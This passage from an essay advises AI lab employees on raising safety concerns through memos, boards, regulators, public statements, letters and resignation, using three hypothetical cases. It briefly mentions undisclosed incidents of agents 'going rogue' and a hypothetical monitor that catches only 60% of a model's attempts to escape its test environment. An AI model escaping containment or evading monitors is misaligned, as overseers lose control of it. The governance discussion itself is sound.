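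Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks something like this already happens. He says many people at the labs, particularly Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts, and that some are too confident about what comes next because they bet on AI early and have repeatedly been right. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats seriously. He complains that September's outcry left little room for people who hold both views.

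His evidence about lab culture comes mostly from his own encounters and those of his friends, so it is no more representative than a dozen video interviews. But he is surely right that people absorb the views of those around them. David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation, joined the company in 2023 sceptical of both AI boosters and AI doomsayers. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he left three years later no longer sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong. He probably both learned something outsiders don't know and picked up his colleagues' assumptions, and he might not be able to separate the two himself.

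Employees can guard against this by writing down their estimates before they hear others'. They should also welcome low estimates. The OpenAI employee who called the risk tiny in 2025 gave the public the same kind of information as Hubinger did. A lab will mislead people if only frightening estimates earn respect there, just as surely as it would if only reassuring ones did.

### Comparing the routes

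An employee who decides to raise a concern can do so in several ways, and many of them can be combined.

| Route | What it can achieve | When it fails | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | A corrected claim, a repeated test or a delayed launch | Managers agree but won't act, or the decision was made in secret | Dangerous technical details, except from colleagues who need them |
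| Board | An order overruling the chief executive | Directors depend on executives for their information | Users' data and colleagues' private messages that don't bear on the concern |
| Regulator | A demand for records, and sometimes a penalty | No law covers the danger, or nobody at the agency understands it | Model weights, and secrets unrelated to the concern |
| Public statement of belief | Voters and colleagues learn what a named insider thinks | Listeners can't check it, or take it for marketing | Test results, unreleased models and what colleagues said in confidence |
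| Joint letter | Evidence that many people share a concern, with less risk for each | The wording is so mild that it hides what they believe | Confidential facts, and the names of people who signed anonymously |
| Resignation | Proof that someone would give up money over the issue | The person doesn't explain why, or is needed inside | Confidential facts, which she must usually still protect after leaving |

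#### Memos, boards and outside evaluators

A memo works best when the employee asks for something the reader can do, such as correcting a number by Friday. A request for the company to slow down may fail even if the reader agrees with it. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, report that the companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to pause, and that Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models.

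Approaching directors or outside experts can be risky even for someone who thinks she has permission. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026, they addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's safety and mission oversight bodies. They said Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable to the people monitoring them. By their account, he coordinated with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Wiblin, OpenAI later said there had been a bigger breach of trust but wouldn't say exactly what it was.

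Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three also said that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, and asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Until a company sets this out, an employee should get written permission for each outside contact and record what she shared.

Outside evaluators working inside the labs could make it easier for employees to raise concerns. In his September essay, Amodei said labs should embed evaluators to report incidents and track safety practices, and that Anthropic would do so whether or not others did. Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). An employee could then show an evaluator a worrying log without taking it out of the company. This would protect the public only if the evaluator could tell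 a regulator about the log without asking the company first.

#### Regulators

Regulators have the most power over a company when it needs something from them. In 2025, former OpenAI employees took their objections to the company's planned restructuring to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI needed his approval, as well as Delaware's, and had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment, Fortune reported. This gave Bonta more leverage than officials have over most AI launches.

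Regulators are also well placed to find out what a company knew and when. According to WYSO, independent researchers told reporters they had found more incidents of OpenAI's agents going rogue that the company knew about but had not disclosed. An official could demand the records and check the dates, and an employee could help by saying which records to ask for, even if she had not copied any.

#### Statements, letters and resignations

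Hubinger's post is a good model for a public statement of belief, because he gave a number, a time period and the kind of AI he feared, and made clear that the view was his own. Others had given such figures before. Axios notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction and that Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%.

Joint letters attract more signatories when they claim less, and Zvi Mowshowitz admired the July letter for using the word "pacing" instead of "pausing" AI. Signatories can clarify their own beliefs by adding a comment, though only 70 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list did.

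The public learns very little from a resignation without a stated reason. In the week that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, two xAI co-founders quit within 24 hours and at least five other xAI staff announced they were leaving, according to CNN (2026). Readers couldn't tell which departures, if any, were about safety. Robinson was clearer when he announced in *The Atlantic* that he was leaving OpenAI. He has argued that governments should regulate advanced AI as strictly as nuclear power or aviation. He also admitted that such announcements had become something of a cliché, so an employee who is counting on her resignation to make news may be disappointed.

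An employee can resign only once, and when she does, she loses her access to the evidence and her vote in any staff survey. If she writes a memo first, she can still go to a regulator or resign later. She should usually try the other routes before resigning, unless she can't do her job without deceiving someone.

### Three employees

The right route depends mainly on what an employee knows and what her company is asking her to do. Three hypothetical employees illustrate this.

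#### A forecaster with no documents

A researcher thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will kill most people within ten years. She bases this on published trends and her experience of the work, and she knows of no false statement by her employer.

A regulator would have nothing to investigate, and her managers have heard such forecasts before. She can do most by telling the public, in her own post or in a comment on a joint letter. She might write, "I think there's about a 15% chance that AI kills most people within ten years. That's a judgement, and colleagues I respect think it's much lower."

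First she should check whether she has signed a non-disparagement agreement, and tell her manager what she plans to post. If she is about to advise executives on an important launch and thinks the post would weaken her advice, she can wait until they have decided. But she should set a date for posting, because each new launch would give her another reason to wait.

She should leave out her company's unreleased models, including hints such as "if you'd seen what I've seen". Nobody could check such a hint, and it would start rumours about a model that may not be the main reason for her estimate.

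#### A tester who knows a safety claim is false

A company has publicly claimed that its monitoring system catches 95% of a model's attempts to escape its test environment. One of the company's testers runs a larger set of trials and finds that the figure is 60%. In 1,000 attempts, the system would miss 400 rather than 50.

She should begin with a memo to the people responsible for the claim, who may not know that the figure is wrong, giving her results and asking for a correction by a set date. If the company is about to release a model that relies on the monitor, she might allow two days, but a month would be reasonable for an old paper that nobody uses.

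If they refuse, she can go to the board or to an embedded evaluator, and then to a regulator. The official needs both figures, the dates and the names of the test records. He needs a list of the tricks that got past the monitor only if he is checking the tests himself, and he should receive it through a secure channel. She should talk to a lawyer before copying anything.

A public post saying that the 95% figure is wrong would reveal a confidential result, so it would be much riskier for her than the forecaster's post. Attackers could also learn from it that the monitor is weak before anyone has fixed it. If every official route fails and people are relying on the claim, she could say publicly, without explaining how the monitor fails, that she no longer stands behind the claim. Even that would reveal something, so she would need to be confident that the warning would help the public more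 than the attackers.

#### A writer told to mislead people

A manager tells a technical writer to say in a safety report that testers "found no evidence" that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The writer knows the testers never tested for this. The sentence would be literally true, but readers would assume they had checked.

She can offer an accurate sentence: "We have not tested whether this model could help someone make a biological weapon." If her manager accepts it, she doesn't need to tell anyone else. If he insists on the original, she should refuse to write it and ask him to put the instruction in writing, which may make him reconsider and will leave a record if he doesn't.

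The influence argument can't excuse the writer if she complies, because she would be writing the deception herself. It might justify keeping an opinion to herself while she tries to change a decision. She also can't wait for a better moment, as the forecaster can, because she has to decide before the report goes out.

If she refuses to write the sentence, a colleague may write it instead. Once the company publishes it, she knows, as the tester does, that a safety claim is misleading people who may rely on it. She can take it to the board and then to a regulator. The regulator could check her account by asking the company for the test results, which don't exist because the company never ran the tests. This check wouldn't give the regulator any information that would help a terrorist.
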